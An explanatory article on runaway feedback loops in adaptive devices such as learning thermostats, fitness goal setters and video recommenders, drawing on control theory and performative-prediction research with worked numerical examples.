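# Runaway feedback loops in adaptive household and personal devices

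## How household devices learn from the people they affect

An adaptive device is a device or app that changes its settings or suggestions according to data about its user's behaviour. A learning thermostat builds a heating schedule from the times when people turn its dial. A fitness watch uses last week's exercise to suggest next week's goal, and a video service picks the next video based on what the viewer has already watched.

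Such devices also affect the behaviour they learn from. A warm living room changes what people wear in it, and what they wear affects whether they adjust the heating. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output affects the data that determine its next output. In the control engineering textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) describe feedback more generally as two or more systems connected so that each influences the other, and they warn that simple cause-and-effect reasoning becomes difficult in such cases because the argument is circular. If an adaptive device starts with a mistaken estimate of what its user wants, its own actions can produce behaviour that seems to confirm the estimate.

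### One evening with a learning thermostat

Several of Google's Nest thermostats have a feature called Auto-Schedule, which is on by default. Google's *How Nest thermostats learn* explains how the feature works on the Nest Thermostat E and the first three generations of the Nest Learning Thermostat, in enough detail to trace what it does over an evening.

Suppose a woman installs a Nest Learning Thermostat on a Monday in winter and turns the ring to 70 °F at seven in the evening. The thermostat holds that temperature until somebody changes it, and adds it to the schedule it is building. It also measures the room temperature and estimates whether anyone is home from how often people adjust it or walk past it. On Tuesday, the schedule predicts that she will want 70 °F at seven, so the heating may come on at six to warm the room in time. But she comes home wet from the rain, feels chilly, and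 turns the ring to 73 °F. This is an override, a user's manual change to the device's chosen setting. The thermostat also uses it as training data, adding 73 °F to the schedule for the following days.

On Wednesday the room is at 73 °F when she walks in. She is dry this time and would have been content with 70 °F, but 73 °F is not unpleasant, so she takes off her jumper and doesn't turn the ring. Wednesday's data contains no evidence against 73 °F, partly because the thermostat had already warmed the room. The woman is invented, but the thermostat's behaviour follows Google's description.

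After about a week, the thermostat becomes less sensitive and learns only from a pattern of at least two similar changes. Similar changes on a Monday and a Tuesday reset all five weekdays, and a Friday and a Saturday together reset the whole week. Changes on two evenings can therefore set the temperature for five others on which nobody adjusted the thermostat. According to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*, Auto-Schedule chooses only temperatures that a person has set at least once, and it does not change entries the owner has added by hand. This prevents it from extrapolating to 80 °F if nobody has set that temperature, but it also means that it never tries an unused temperature, such as 68 °F, to find out whether people would accept it.

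The fourth-generation model uses a successor called Smart Schedule. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, it too learns from adjustments, and it can use a motion sensor and the location of the owner's phone to change the timing of the night setting or add energy-saving temperatures. Owners can let it make changes automatically, have it ask first, or switch it off. Google describes the new model as learning differently from earlier ones, so findings about an older Nest may not apply to it.

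### A fast loop and a slow one

An ordinary thermostat also has a feedback loop, but a stable one. Its owner chooses a setpoint, the value that a controller is meant to hold. The thermostat compares the measured temperature with the setpoint and uses the difference, which engineers call the error, to switch the heating on or off. Åström and Murray note that a good thermostat switches the heater off slightly before the room reaches the setpoint, because heaters and sensors respond with a lag.

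This is negative feedback. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Feedback*, an online reference on systems theory, defines feedback as negative when new data push the result in the opposite direction to previous results. For example, heating turns on when a room is cold and turns off once it is warm. Feedback is positive when new data push the result further in the same direction, so that the effects accumulate.

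A learning thermostat keeps the fast loop and adds a slow one, which runs over days and determines the setpoint. Control engineers have long built machines with two loops. The trade magazine Machine Design describes adaptive controllers in which an outer loop adjusts the parameters of an inner loop, which does the ordinary controlling. *Adaptive Control*, a set of Lund University lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, shows the same arrangement, but with a setpoint that comes from outside both loops. An adaptive autopilot on a ship, for example, may change how hard it turns the rudder, but the crew still choose the course. In a learning thermostat, the slow loop changes the setpoint itself, even though no sensor can measure what temperature the household wants.

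The slow loop, in which a device learns from people's adjustments, often corrects its own errors. If the living room is too hot, somebody turns the thermostat down and the schedule follows, which is negative feedback. The correction fails when people adapt to the setting instead, for example by changing their clothes. If living with a setting makes people move it further in the same direction, the feedback becomes positive. Whether the setting then levels off or runs away depends on the loop gain, the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies an error.

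Bernhardsson and Åström give a mathematical reason why data gathered under a controller's influence can mislead. Let *y(t)* be the measured output of a process at time *t*, *u(t)* the controller's action and *e(t)* random noise, with

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + e(t).

Here *a* is the share of the last value that persists and *b* is the strength of the controller's action. Now let the controller always respond in proportion to the output, so that u(t) = −k·y(t). Substitution gives

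y(t) = (a − b·k)·y(t−1) + e(t),

and the data reveal only the combination a − b·k. With k = 1, a process with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 behaves exactly like one with a = 1.2 and b = 0.8, since both leave 0.4. More data of the same sort will never separate them. The controller would have to act differently now and then, and the slides mention a branch of the field, dual control, that disturbs the process on purpose to obtain better information. The equations concern physical processes, and a household's taste is not a coefficient, but the difficulty carries over: a house that has stood at 73 °F every evening yields no evidence about evenings at 70 °F.

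### What an override measures

A system's objective is whatever its design makes it pursue, often a number it maximizes or minimizes. A household wants roughly comfort at a bearable cost, which no device can measure directly. Designers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they really want. For heating, the usual proxy is how often occupants override the system. *CityLearn v2* (2024), which presents a simulator for managing energy in buildings, treats overrides as generally a sign of discomfort. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025), a study of a heating and cooling system that learns from its occupants, takes the small number of overrides as a sign that the system has learned their preferences.

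That reading is reasonable for large errors but less so for small ones. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, analysed records from 27,764 ecobee thermostats whose owners had agreed to share their data. Half of the 8 °F corrections were made within about 15 minutes, and half of the 2 °F corrections within about 30 minutes. These figures leave out discomfort that people never corrected.

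People sometimes change the temperature by hand for reasons other than dissatisfaction with the automation. In the roughly 1,400 single-occupant homes Kane and Sharma focused on, the average occupant made 0.9 manual changes a day, and more than half of these replaced a setting the same person had made earlier. About a fifth of users followed one manual change with several more in a row. Kane and Sharma connect this habit with the common misunderstanding that turning the dial further heats the room faster, as if the dial were a valve. Someone who believes this and wants 70 °F may well set 76 °F and turn it down later. If the thermostat stores the 76 °F as a preference, it will be using a temperature the person never wanted.

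A lack of manual changes is even harder to interpret. People in the ecobee data rarely overrode the thermostat's automatic "smart" features. Kane and Sharma suggest that users may trust these features more, but note that the data also contained few events involving them. Their analysis of comfort kept only homes with at least ten manual changes, and only changes made within two hours of the previous one, because earlier experiments had found that people fully adapted to a room by then. Both choices suit a study of how discomfort leads to action, but they exclude the households that matter most here, those that rarely change the setting because it suits them or because they have got used to it.

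### Other devices, other proxies

The same gap between what a device measures and what its owner wants runs through the other products in this field.

| Device | What it measures | What it changes | What its owner wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning thermostat | Manual adjustments, room temperature, motion | The temperature schedule | Comfort at a bearable cost |
| Automatic feeder | Food left in the bowl | When it dispenses food, and how much | A healthy pet |
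| Fitness app or watch | Steps and other activity | The suggested or automatic goal | Better fitness |
| Sleep app | Estimated sleep, time awake, heart rate | A score or a recommended bedtime | To feel rested |
| Autoplay | Time watched | The next video | Something worth watching |

The products differ considerably in how much they learn. Petlibro's Granary 2 feeder can weigh the bowl continuously and top it up whenever the food falls below a threshold, within a daily limit. The owner sets both numbers and the feeder does not change them, so it is more like the plain thermostat than the learning one. The Apple Watch, by contrast, suggests new activity goals every Monday based on previous performance, according to Apple. Garmin's *Auto Goal* (2025) describes a daily step goal that the device sets automatically from earlier activity.

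Sleep trackers often use the wearer's own past as the standard. Oura, which makes a sensor ring, bases its bedtime advice partly on the nights when the wearer had the highest sleep scores and lowest resting heart rates. Apple calculates its sleep score from estimated sleep duration, interruptions, and how closely the time the wearer fell asleep matches recent nights. If the advice leads people to change their bedtimes, later advice and scores will draw on nights that the advice influenced.

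Autoplay starts the next video without a request from the viewer. A recommender system, software that chooses which items to show a particular person, usually picks that video. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) offer a deliberately simple model of a viewer's boredom. The viewer has an attention span *x*, and each video has a quality *q*. Time watched is q·x, and after each video the attention span becomes 0.5·x + q. With videos of quality 1, attention span and time watched both settle at 2. If the quality drops to 0.5, time watched falls immediately to 1, then keeps falling towards 0.5 even though the videos get no worse, because the dull videos reduce the viewer's attention span. A recommender that assumed a fixed attention span would misinterpret that further decline.

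### What counts as a documented feedback loop

Dean and colleagues model the system's effect on the user and the user's effect on the system with separate equations. If the attention span in their example stayed the same whatever the viewer saw, they would consider the example at most a trivial model of interaction. Documenting a real feedback loop likewise requires evidence both that the device changed the user's behaviour and that the changed behaviour altered the device.

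Evidence often covers only half of the feedback loop. A help page can establish that a thermostat learns from overrides, but not that the thermostat changed anyone's habits. *The Personalization Paradox* (Ontañón and Zhu, 2021) cites research in which predictive text led people to write shorter and more predictable sentences. This is evidence of an effect on users, but not that the software then learned from those sentences. The paper's best-known kind of example is a thought experiment in which Netflix wrongly concludes that a viewer likes only science fiction and then shows them nothing else.

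Ontañón and Zhu also point out that a device's influence on a person does not always confirm its estimate of them. The viewer who is shown science fiction may tire of it and want documentaries, so the preference the device is trying to estimate changes. They encountered the problem in their own app, which showed people other users' step counts to encourage exercise. They left out competition and similar features so that the app would not steer people towards the comparisons it was trying to measure. They concede that this may have made the app less effective at encouraging people to walk more.

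A fault alone is not a runaway feedback loop, because it doesn't depend on learning. A power cut can leave a house cold whether or not the thermostat learns. Other faults are measurement errors. Petlibro warns that thick, soft carpet can interfere with its feeder's scale, which could make the feeder serve the wrong amount, and Kane and Sharma cite a study in which infrared motion sensors detected occupants only 33% of the time. But a fault can start a loop. If a thermostat wrongly treats the house as empty, and the cold occupant's response then changes the schedule, the thermostat's learning has preserved the sensor's mistake.

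Fixed defaults do not adapt to the people they affect. According to Google, which owns Fitbit, a new Fitbit activity tracker starts with a goal of 10,000 steps a day, and users can change it themselves. The goal may well get people walking, but how much they walk does not change the goal. Similarly, the Basic Schedule on the Nest Thermostat E does not adapt when users adjust the temperature.

Evidence that passes the test varies in strength. Controlled trials give the best evidence that a device changed behaviour, because researchers randomly assign people to different versions of it, which makes the device the most likely cause of any lasting difference between the groups. Field studies observe people, sometimes tens of thousands of them, using their own devices at home, as in the ecobee data. They capture real habits, but the causes are harder to identify. A family that stops adjusting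 the thermostat in March may have got used to the setting, or the weather may have warmed up.

In a single-person test, one user deliberately varies their behaviour and records how the device responds. The test can provide a fair amount of information about the device, since other units with the same software and settings should follow the same rule, but it provides little about people in general.

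User complaints are the weakest grade of evidence, useful mainly for showing where to look. A writer for Cult of Mac, a news site about Apple products, reported that the Apple Watch kept suggesting higher weekly goals until nobody could have met them. In *iWatch weekly summary move goal* (2023), a post on Apple's support forum, the owner of an older watch wrote that the suggestions had stopped, and could not tell whether Apple had changed something or the watch was faulty.

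## When a feedback loop settles, drifts or runs away

An error shrinks on each trip round the loop if the loop gain is below 1 and grows if the gain is above 1. A small change in the gain can make a large difference to a home, as the hypothetical case of a thermostat owner illustrates.

Suppose she would choose 20 °C if she had never lived with the device. The learned setting lies *e* degrees above that, so a setting of 22 °C means e = 2. She partly gets used to the warmth, and the temperature she finds comfortable rises by a·e. With a = 0 she would not adapt at all, and with a = 1 she would adapt completely. A value above 1 would mean that a warm room leaves her wanting one that is warmer still, perhaps because she has put her jumpers away. She also overshoots when she corrects the setting: she usually turns the dial just after coming in from the cold, and leaves it *d* degrees above what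 she will find comfortable an hour later. The thermostat stores the result as its new setting, whose error is

next e = a·e + d.

The number *a* is the loop gain. If the overshoot *d* is 0.5 °C and the thermostat starts with the correct setting, the error in degrees Celsius grows as follows.

| Round | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
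| 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 1.50 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.72 | 2.00 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 2.05 | 2.50 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.26 | 5.00 | 7.97 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 4.39 | 10.00 | 28.64 |

With a = 0.5, the setting levels off 1 °C too high. With a = 0.9, it levels off 5 °C too high, but takes about forty rounds to get within a tenth of a degree of that. With a = 1, it climbs by half a degree every round without end, and with a = 1.1, each step is a tenth larger than the one before.

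The setting stops moving when e = a·e + d, which gives a final error of e = d/(1 − a). This is a stable point, meaning that retraining (recalculating the setting from the newest data) leaves the setting unchanged, because the data it produces lead back to the same setting. The loop multiplies the half-degree overshoot by 1/(1 − a), which is 2 when a = 0.5, 10 when a = 0.9 and 100 when a = 0.99. At a = 1 the formula divides by zero, and no stable point exists. At a = 1.1 there is a stable point at 15 °C, but a thermostat that starts at any other setting moves away from it.

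By the same algebra, each round multiplies an early mistake's distance from the stable point by *a*. If the thermostat starts 3 °C too high with a = 0.5, the next errors are 2, 1.5 and 1.25 °C, approaching the same 1 °C as before. So the effect of one odd evening fades if the loop gain is below 1, but the effect of a small bias that she repeats every time persists.

Early on, it is hard to tell whether a household's loop will settle, drift or run away. After five rounds, loop gains of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 produce errors of 2.05, 2.50 and 3.05 °C, and ordinary day-to-day variation could easily hide the difference. These values of *a* are illustrative, not measured, and in a real house *a* would not stay constant, because someone who adapts almost fully to one extra degree will not adapt to ten. The formula therefore describes the start of a runaway better than its end, which comes when the occupant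 rebels or the dial reaches its maximum.

### Perfect predictions of the wrong temperature

Once her thermostat has levelled off at 21 °C, the owner with a = 0.5 now finds 20.5 °C comfortable, overshoots by half a degree, and sets 21 °C. The thermostat predicted this setting exactly, but the room is still a degree warmer than she would have chosen unaided.

With a = 0.9, the thermostat's predictions improve while the room drifts further from the temperature she wants. Its error in predicting her next setting falls from 0.5 °C at the start to 0.17 °C after ten rounds and 0.06 °C after twenty. Over the same rounds, the room goes from exactly right to 3.26 °C and then 4.39 °C too warm. A designer who judged the thermostat by how well it predicts her settings, or by how small her overrides are, would see steady progress.

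Even cleverer statistics cannot show from the thermostat's settings alone whether they will suit the owner. Suppose the thermostat records three settings in a row: 20, 20.5 and 20.95 °C. The second step is 0.9 times the first, so a = 0.9 and the settings will level off at 25 °C. A different owner might really want 25 °C, get nine-tenths used to whatever temperature the room is, and never overshoot. If her thermostat also starts at 20 °C, it will record the same three settings, and every later setting will match as well. The final 25 °C is right for her but 5 °C too warm for the first owner. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two owners, so the evidence has to come from outside the loop, such as a record of the temperature each of them chose before buying the device.

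The temperature an owner would choose unaided is arguably the wrong standard. Someone who has got used to 25 °C may be content there, and in each case that levels off, her room is only half a degree warmer than she now prefers. That is a reasonable view of comfort, but the extra heat also raises her heating bill. The thermostat's accurate predictions cannot show which standard is right.

### Drift, runaway, ratchet, oscillation and lock-in

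Drift is the slow movement of a learned setting away from where the user would have put it without the device's influence. For the owner with a = 0.9, the setting drifts more and more slowly until it stops at 25 °C. Runaway is drift that continues until something outside the loop stops it, as with a = 1 or a = 1.1. In a recommender model by Jiang and colleagues, a viewer's interests can run away similarly.

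A ratchet can move a setting even if the user never adapts. An energy-saving thermostat might lower the night temperature by half a degree after every night without an override, and raise it only after one. It starts at 18 °C, which suits the sleeper, but she will not get out of bed to override it until it falls below 15 °C. After seven nights it is at 14.5 °C. The thermostat kept lowering the temperature because she did nothing, but her inaction meant only that the room was bearable. Fitness goals that rise after each success have the same structure.

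When the loop gain, a, is negative, the errors oscillate because each correction overshoots in the opposite direction from the last. Suppose a room is 2 °C too warm and the owner turns the dial to 2 °C below what she wants, then does the reverse the next day. Here a = −1, and the errors run 2, −2, 2, −2 indefinitely. With a = −0.5 they run 2, −1, 0.5, −0.25 and shrink towards zero, and with a = −1.5 they run 2, −3, 4.5 and keep growing. The sign of the loop gain determines whether the errors alternate, and its size determines whether they shrink.

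Lock-in means that a setting stays wherever it happened to land, because the device gets no data that could move it. If the owner adapts completely (a = 1) and never overshoots (d = 0), a setting of 22 °C stays at 22 °C, and a setting of 19 °C would have stayed at 19 °C. When the loop gain is below 1, the setting returns to its stable point after a guest turns the dial down for an evening, but under lock-in the guest's setting becomes permanent. Devices that restrict what people can choose produce lock-in more directly. Ontañón and Zhu, for example, imagine a viewer who can express a taste only for the science fiction on offer.

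### Performative prediction

Economists noticed long ago that a public forecast can change the outcome it predicts. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered him by showing that at least one forecast comes true after publication if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast and both lie within the same fixed range.

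The argument can be drawn on a square plot, with the forecast on the horizontal axis, the outcome on the vertical axis, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge must touch the diagonal. The same holds for a thermostat dial with a highest and a lowest setting, provided the owner's response has no sudden jumps. Even with a = 1.1, at least one setting on the dial is self-confirming, though it may be the highest.

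In modern machine learning, people retrain a model repeatedly instead of making a single forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues built a general theory of this process in *Performative Prediction* (2021). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their opening example is a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

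Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers; in a thermostat, θ is the learned setting. Let z stand for a piece of data, such as the temperature the owner next chooses. The theory centers on the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the probabilities of the data that would arise if the designers put model θ to use. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly model θ fits the data point z. In repeated retraining, the designers use the current model θₜ, collect data from D(θₜ), and choose as θₜ₊₁ the θ with the lowest average loss on those data.

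A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower loss on the data it then produced. The data at hand is enough to check stability, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would have behaved under models that nobody has tried. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the model's users observe no evidence against it there.

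Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point under conditions that involve three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the model affects the data. If two models differ by some amount, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift one set of probabilities to turn it into the other.
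- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss function changes when the model or the data change.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss function curves upwards around its lowest point. A large γ means a steep-sided bowl, whose lowest point is hard to shift.

Repeated retraining converges if ε < γ/β. If two models are a distance Δ apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε·Δ, which changes the slope of the loss by at most β·ε·Δ. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most (β·ε/γ)·Δ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most β·ε/γ. When that factor is below 1, retraining leads to the same model from any starting point.

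The thermostat is about the simplest case. We measure its setting by the error e, so θ = e. The owner's next choice is z = a·θ + d, with no randomness. The loss is half the squared error of the prediction, ½(z − θ)². Its slope with respect to θ is θ − z, which changes by one unit when either θ or z changes by one, so β = 1. Its curvature is also 1, so γ = 1. Two settings that differ by one degree lead to choices that differ by *a* degrees, so ε = a. The loss is lowest at θ = z, so retraining gives θₜ₊₁ = a·θₜ + d, the equation behind the table. The condition ε < γ/β then becomes a < 1.

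Small influence does not ensure that retraining settles unless the other two conditions also hold. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss function is a straight slope instead of a bowl, so retraining always jumps to one end of the permitted range. The model then alternates between the two extremes forever, however weakly it affects the data. Retraining can also fail to settle when the data respond suddenly to a change in the prediction. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever and no stable point exists. A household could behave like this if a person opens the window as soon as the radiator passes a certain temperature.

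"Performative Prediction" illustrates the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With numbers chosen here for convenience, a forecast of 50% plus θ produces heads with a probability of 70% plus one-fifth of θ. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The example also includes a mirror-image coin that favours tails, and it scores forecasts by squared error. Under that setup, the optimal forecast for the first coin is about 83%. The coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time, so the forecast is too high, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

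Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this distinction to separate two ways of predicting well. *Learning* fits the current data, while *steering* pushes people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Ordinary retraining optimises only for learning, because it treats the latest data as fixed, although it may change people's behaviour as a side effect. Stable and optimal points need not be far apart. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between them is at most 2·L·ε/γ, where L is the greatest rate at which the loss can change as the data change.

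For the thermostat with a = 0.5, the stable and optimal points coincide at 21 °C, because the prediction there is perfect and the loss cannot be lower than zero. A designer would therefore gain nothing by computing the optimal point instead of the stable one. Both points are defined by how well the thermostat predicts the dial setting, and neither definition takes into account the owner's unaided preference of 20 °C.

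### Retraining when the device's influence is strong

The condition a < 1 excludes every case in which a system's influence is strong. Two papers from 2026 cover those cases, and the results in both are more favorable to retraining than those of the earlier theory.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) begins with a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. Actual watch time depends partly on the video's quality, which Hardt calls the stable signal, and partly on the prediction itself, because the platform displays videos with higher predictions more prominently. The average watch time is α·f* + β·h, where f* is the stable signal, α its strength, h the platform's prediction and β the strength of the feedback. This β corresponds to the thermostat's *a* and is unrelated to the smoothness β in the earlier theory. Retraining again gives an equation of the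 form next = β·current + constant. The method of finding the loop gain from three successive settings is a special case of a result in Hardt's paper, which also works when retraining does not converge.

Hardt adds a penalty δ for large predictions. This divides the result of each retraining step by 1 + δ, so the loop gain falls from β to β/(1 + δ), and a large enough penalty makes the loop settle however strong the feedback is. Applied to a thermostat, such a penalty would pull each new setting towards a reference temperature. In the runaway case, a = 1.1, a penalty of δ = 1 and a reference of 18 °C put each new setting halfway between the owner's choice and 18 °C. The loop gain drops to 0.55, and the temperature levels off at about 18.3 °C. The designer's choice of reference now largely determines where the temperature settles, and the owner who wanted 20 °C is too cold.

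Hardt says that retraining recovers only the direction of the stable signal, not its size. On a video platform, this means it recovers the ranking of videos but not the number of minutes. Hardt argues that even if clicks depend 90% on how prominently the platform displays an item and only 10% on its quality, repeated optimization will eventually settle on quality. With rescaling after every round, a measure of the angle between the platform's predictions and true quality shrinks by at least a tenth each time, so cutting it to a tenth takes at most about 22 rounds. This is enough for a recommender system, which needs only a ranking, but it is little help to a thermostat, which needs an actual temperature.

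Even the ranking is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for all items. When it varies, Hardt's formula for the stable prediction becomes the item's signal divided by 1 − β, where β is that item's feedback strength. Suppose one video has a signal of 1.0 and a feedback strength of 0.5, while a slightly worse one has a signal of 0.8 and a feedback strength of 0.7. Their stable predictions are 2.0 and about 2.7, so the worse video ranks first. A penalty changes the divisor to 1 + δ − β, and the better video ranks first again if δ is above 0.5. With δ = 1, the predictions are about 0.67 for the better video and 0.62 for the worse one.

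Hardt shows that if the feedback stays safely below the threshold, the effect of the system's starting point fades even when circumstances change. Under regular changes such as the seasons, the system then settles into a repeating cycle instead of a single value. But when circumstances change, the loop gain can't be reliably estimated from successive steps, because a change in the weather can look like a change in the owner's response.

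The paper applies the same arithmetic to language models trained partly on text written by earlier models. If every round includes a fixed share of new human text, the starting model's influence shrinks geometrically. If developers instead keep all the old data and add equal amounts of human and generated text each round, the error still shrinks towards zero, but only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. In both cases, a continuing supply of data that the model did not influence corrects the loop.

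Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, drop nearly all assumptions about how people respond. Sometimes no single stable model exists, as in the example that alternates between 0 and 1. Even where one does exist, it can be hard to find. They cite a recent proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, when feedback is strong, finding it belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. Farina and Perdomo therefore look for a stable mixture of models. The system picks at random from the models it has used so far, and the mixture is stable if no single model would have done better, on average, on the data that the mixture produced.

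They show that any *no-regret* algorithm arrives at such a mixture. Regret is the difference between an algorithm's total loss and the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, and an algorithm has no regret if this difference, averaged over all rounds, shrinks towards zero. If the loss has enough curvature, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch is a no-regret algorithm. In the alternating example, a system that starts at 0 and then always predicts the average of all past outcomes produces 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on. Its predictions approach one half, which in this case is also the optimal prediction.

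Farina and Perdomo present this as an explanation of why common learning methods do not produce runaway feedback loops. The thermostat example is a reason to read that claim more cautiously. Suppose the owner has a = 1.1 and the device uses the average of all her past choices instead of the latest one. The error then takes about 620 rounds to pass 5 °C, or about 20 months at one round a day, whereas with the original method it does so in the eighth round. The delay is a large improvement in practice, because she will probably have noticed by then, but the setting still climbs until it reaches the top of the dial. Their theorem requires a bounded range, and a thermostat stuck at its maximum can satisfy their definition of stability because no other setting would predict her choices better. They acknowledge that stable is not the same as good, and cite worst cases in which a stable solution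 has the highest possible loss.

Their results also cover two situations that matter in homes. One is habit, where people respond to everything a system has done in the past, not just its latest setting. The other is a household with several adaptive devices, each of which changes the data that the others learn from. An earlier theorem guaranteed that such a group would settle, but only if the square root of the sum of their squared loop gains was below 1. Two devices with loop gains of 0.8 each meet this condition alone but fail it together, because their combined value is 1.13. Farina and Perdomo don't need this condition, but they again guarantee only a stable mixture, which may not make the home comfortable.

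### Calm output, drifting parameters

Control engineers met a related problem around 1980 in machines that adjust themselves. Their adaptive controllers had mathematical proofs of stability, but these assumed that the designers knew the machine's basic structure. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) studied what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong, as it always is in practice.

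In their simulations, a controller adjusted two internal parameters to make a simple machine behave like an ideal model. The controller's design left out some fast internal motion in the machine. They gave the system a constant command of 2.0 and added a small, steady oscillation, 0.5·sin(8t), to the measured output. The output appeared to settle, with only a modest regular ripple, but one of the parameters kept drifting until the controller became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect. The output stayed steady but slightly wrong for a long time while the parameter grew.

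The cause is how such controllers learn. At each moment the controller multiplies the current error by another measured signal and adds the result to the parameter. If the same oscillation is present in both, the product does not average out to zero, so the parameter keeps accumulating small contributions that never decay. The thermostat with a = 1 accumulates its half degrees in the same way. Rohrs and colleagues found that a smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the failure take four times as long.

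Rohrs and colleagues also found a faster kind of failure. At 16.1 radians per second, the machine's response lagged by exactly half a cycle, which turned negative feedback into positive feedback. A command that oscillated at that frequency made the system unstable, while a slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second did not. Designers can avoid dangerous commands but can't choose which disturbances reach a machine. The researchers concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence.

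A loop can also drift when its data vary too little. Engineers call a signal *persistently exciting* if it varies enough, for long enough, to determine every parameter. Without such a signal, the system's variables can suddenly burst into large swings and then subside, as Anderson described in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985).

The process equation from Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides shows how such a burst can arise. Each new value is (p − b·k) times the last, plus noise, where *p* is the persistence, *b* is the strength of the controller's action and *k* is its response. With the earlier values, p = 0.9, b = 0.5 and k = 1, the data determine only the difference p − b = 0.4, so the estimates can drift to, say, p = 0.5 and b = 0.1. The controller then recalculates *k* to cancel the disturbance completely, which according to its estimates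 requires k = 0.5/0.1 = 5. The real process now multiplies each value by 0.9 − 0.5·5 = −1.6, so the output changes sign and grows by 60% at every step.

The burst also provides the data needed to correct the estimates. Data collected at k = 5 give p − 5b = −1.6, which together with p − b = 0.4 yields the true values, p = 0.9 and b = 0.5. The controller then corrects itself and the output settles. But data from a settled output are uninformative, so the estimates can begin to drift again.

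Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe the slow drift as a new kind of instability that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters. Researchers have disagreed about how widely the warning applies. When Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published their paper in a journal, an editor noted how much discussion it had already caused, and a commentary by Karl Åström followed it. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the paper as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, and treats the failure it describes, along with bursting, as something engineers have since learned to explain and prevent. Espana and Praly (1993) qualify Anderson's earlier explanation that bursting results from too little variation, stressing that starting conditions and outside influences also need study.

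A learning thermostat is less exposed to this sort of drift than those controllers were. Sensor noise alone cannot move the Nest's Auto-Schedule to a new temperature, because somebody has to set that temperature first. But the thermostat is more exposed when a household stops touching the dial, because its data then has almost no variation. A room that is 2 °C too warm does not produce the burst of corrective data that an unstable machine does.

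## Thermostats that take a temporary change for a lasting preference

When someone turns the dial, a learning thermostat records the temperature and the time, but not the reason. Someone who lowers the cooling setting on a hot afternoon may want a cooler house every afternoon, or only while a guest is staying. Yang and Newman's *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* describes the Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, as the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Its designers had to decide how the device should treat such adjustments, and their approach has changed over the years.

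### What each version does without asking

Nest Labs' white paper *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) reports that, in trials before the company launched its thermostat, people were unhappy when the device saved energy by turning the temperature down to a number they had never set. In the same trials, people given a ready-made schedule tended to over-adjust, and ended up with a schedule that used more energy than if the thermostat had started with none. The company therefore gave the first Nest an empty schedule and restricted the thermostat to temperatures that somebody had chosen.

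The finding about ready-made schedules describes a complete feedback loop, in which the preset schedule changed how people turned the dial and their turns then changed the schedule. Those turns resemble the overshoot *d* in the earlier thermostat owner example, except that here the device provoked them. The white paper does not report how many testers there were, or any temperatures or energy readings, so the company's statement is the only evidence for the finding.

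The 2011 model changed its schedule without prompting the user or displaying an explanation. Its Auto-Away feature also switched to an energy-saving temperature if the motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours.

Enhanced Auto-Schedule, which Nest Labs released in November 2014, used more evidence than the old algorithm, taking in the owner's whole history of adjustments, the room temperature and whether anyone was home. The company's example is an owner who at first wanted 72 °F at nine in the morning and a few weeks later began turning the dial to 69 °F. The old algorithm would have missed the change, but the new one lowered the setting. The new version also gave more weight to changes that saved energy, which created a mild ratchet, although the restriction on temperatures still limited it.

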